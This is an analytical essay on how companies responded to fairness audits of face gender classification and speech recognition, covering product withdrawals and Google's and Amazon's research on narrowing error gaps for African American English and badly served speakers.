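Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits of face software can harm the people they are supposed to protect. If auditors show that a product fails on darker-skinned women, its maker has a reason to collect many more photos of them, perhaps without asking. Customers may then use the improved product to watch them. The warning is credible because Raji, Gebru and their co-author Buolamwini had all worked on the audits. Sony's later benchmark avoids collecting photos without permission by using paid,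 consenting subjects, but each picture costs much more.

The withdrawals came in June 2020, during the protests for racial equity. IBM shut down its service, while Microsoft and Amazon restricted only police use. MIT News quotes a Quartz report that Gender Shades had inspired IBM's decision. The audit probably gave critics inside and outside the companies a strong argument, but it had been public for more than two years by then. The timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

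Google had a different reason for changing its Cloud Vision service, which stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" and began to return words such as "person". A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". If so, more varied training data can't fix the product, because even a classifier that always agreed with human observers would mislabel some people. Biometric Update linked the decision to the 2019 test by Scheuerman and colleagues, in which commercial services misclassified about 30 percent of trans men.

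Microsoft followed two years later, and also retired its estimates of emotion, age, smiles, hair and make-up. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that academics and activists had complained for years that such tools could be biased, unreliable or invasive, and that Microsoft acknowledged some of these problems. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said AI systems had to be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve" (Fortune, 2022).

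Microsoft withdrew gender classification, which had been the subject of the audit. It kept the features that identify people and verify their identity, which most of the politicians had been worried about, but required customers to apply for access. New customers had to apply at once, and existing customers had a year. *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* incorrectly reported that Microsoft was retiring these features too.

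Microsoft gave up its gender classifier even though it had been the most accurate of the five in the 2018 retest, which suggests that benchmark accuracy was no longer the main concern. Amazon still offers gender labels, with advice on how to use them.

### Google's attempt to narrow the speech gap

The 2020 speech audit named Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as Gender Shades had named the three companies it audited. The Stanford News announcement of the results included no reply from any of the five. In it, Sharad Goel, who oversaw the work, said that "we can't count on companies to regulate themselves" and called for audits by independent experts. The most detailed responses came later, in research papers by company employees.

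Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, cited the audit and tried to improve one of Google's recognizers for short voice searches. They lacked suitable training data. Only about 5 percent of the recordings in their original data came from the southern states, and a program classified only 2 percent of those as African American English. Public collections such as CORAAL contain long interviews, which don't sound much like short voice searches.

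They approached this in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to tell African American English from other varieties, using about 20 hours of CORAAL, 40 hours of YouTube recordings and American speech from Common Voice.
2. They ran it on a huge store of anonymized voice searches and combined its scores with rough locations. This gave them about 8.4 million recordings that were likely to contain African American English.
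3. A larger speech model transcribed these recordings, so people didn't have to.
4. They trained the recognizer further on the results.

The table shows word error rates in percent on two test sets, one with African American English from the South and one with speech from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. The relative gap is the difference between the two error rates divided by the lower one.

| Test set and version | African American English | Mainstream American English | Gap in points | Relative gap |
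|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, before | 6.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 25% |
| South, after | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 15% |
| Large cities, before | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 53% |
| Large cities, after | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 45% |

Garg and colleagues report that in the South, errors on African American English fell by 7.7 percent and the gap with mainstream English fell by 38.9 percent (38.5 percent in their abstract). These are relative figures. The recognizer made one fewer error in every 200 words of African American English, a drop of half a percentage point, which is large relative to an initial gap of 1.3 points. In the large cities, the gap fell by only 15.1 percent, partly because results for mainstream English got slightly worse.

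Garg and colleagues also compared identical phrases of two or three words, as the 2020 audit had done with longer ones. The error rate for African American English fell from 2.1 to 1.8 percent, while the rate for other speech rose from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. This suggests that the recognizer had become better at recognizing the sounds themselves. They calculate a 48.7 percent reduction in disparity, but it would have been about a third if the rate for other speech had stayed at 1.2 percent.

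Training on 3 million southern recordings narrowed the relative gap in the southern test to 10.9 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the full set of selected recordings. But the smaller set produced a higher error rate for both African American English (6.1 percent instead of 6.0) and mainstream English (5.5 percent instead of 5.2), so choosing a system by the gap alone would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

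The main weakness is that the classifier selected both the training and the test recordings. In one broader check, it found only 31 percent of the recordings that people had labelled as African American English. The tests may therefore leave out many speakers whose dialect the classifier doesn't detect, and these speakers may have benefited less. Garg and colleagues recommended testing on speech that the classifier had not selected. They did not say whether Google had put the improved recognizer into a product.

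Google has also worked with Howard University, a historically Black university, to collect recordings of African American English. This addresses the shortage of data more directly than using a classifier to find likely speakers.

### Amazon's search for badly served speakers

Amazon's researchers first looked for the customers its voice assistant served badly. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) did not know individual users' race or background, so they tried two indirect methods.

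The first method used location. The researchers used US census data to find ZIP codes where at least 75 percent of residents shared a demographic trait, and compared the recognizer's confidence there with its confidence elsewhere. They chose the trait with the largest difference, which gave them 431 of about 41,700 ZIP codes. The word error rate in these ZIP codes was 41.7 percent higher than in the rest of the country.

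The second method used no demographic data. A program converted recordings of each customer saying the assistant's wake word into lists of numbers, then grouped similar voices into 50 clusters. The researchers selected the 10 percent of clusters where the recognizer's confidence was lowest. These had a word error rate 65 percent higher than the others and covered 10 percent of speakers, compared with 0.8 percent for the ZIP codes. The gap is larger partly because the method deliberately selects the voices that are hardest to recognize. The method can find people whom no census category describes, but the company can't learn from it who they are.

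Dheram and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap in a newer recognizer, whose error rate was 56.3 percent higher in the badly served ZIP codes than elsewhere. Raising those ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8 to 9 percent reduced the difference to 46.2 percent. Giving the recognizer each recording's group as an input reduced it to 38.5 percent, cutting errors for the badly served group by 10 percent but increasing them for everyone else by 1.6 percent. Combining the two methods gave no further improvement.

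The researchers thought the group had too little training data, even though its original share of that data, 0.8 percent, matched its share of all speakers. A company can include a small group in proportion to its size and still have too few examples to serve it well.

Human transcribers also had trouble with this group's speech. All three people who transcribed a recording disagreed with one another 26 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for other recordings. Some of the recognizer's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the human transcripts. Transcribers who don't know a dialect well can also pass their mistakes on to a system trained on their transcripts.

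Dheram and colleagues never name the demographic trait and give only relative error rates, so readers can't tell whether the group is Black Americans or how high its word error rate is. The paper shows that Amazon could find and reduce a gap, but people outside the company can't use it to check whether the gap from the 2020 audit has closed.

### How the two fields compare

Meta took a more open approach by publishing Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings labeled with the speakers' ethnic groups, which Ginjala and colleagues later used to test nine models. Outsiders can use the collection to calculate error rates for any system they can run, including those of Meta's competitors. But the speakers were prompted to give commands to a device, such as a search for a song, so the collection is less useful for testing how well a system handles ordinary conversation.

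| | Gender classification | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditors name the companies? | Yes, after a private notice | Yes |
| Did they repeat the test? | Yes, in August 2018 | No repeat appears to have been published |
| What figures did companies publish by group? | IBM gave an error rate above a threshold, Microsoft gave ratios, and Amazon reported no significant difference | Google gave error rates for a research system, and Amazon gave relative rates for an unnamed group |
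| Did companies withdraw anything? | Google and Microsoft removed gender labels, and IBM left the market | Not because of the audit, as far as is known |

The public record is much better for gender classification than for speech recognition. Auditors named the companies in both fields, so naming can't explain the difference, and the repeat test of gender classifiers probably matters more. Within months, it independently checked Microsoft's and IBM's claims, and it forced Amazon to defend its product in public. The speech companies have not faced a second test on the same recordings, and their own papers use test sets that outsiders can't obtain.

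Companies can stop predicting gender with little loss to most customers, but withdrawing speech recognition would take a useful tool away from everyone, including Black customers who rely on it to dictate messages or who can't use a keyboard. The only real remedy for those customers is a recognizer that makes fewer mistakes.
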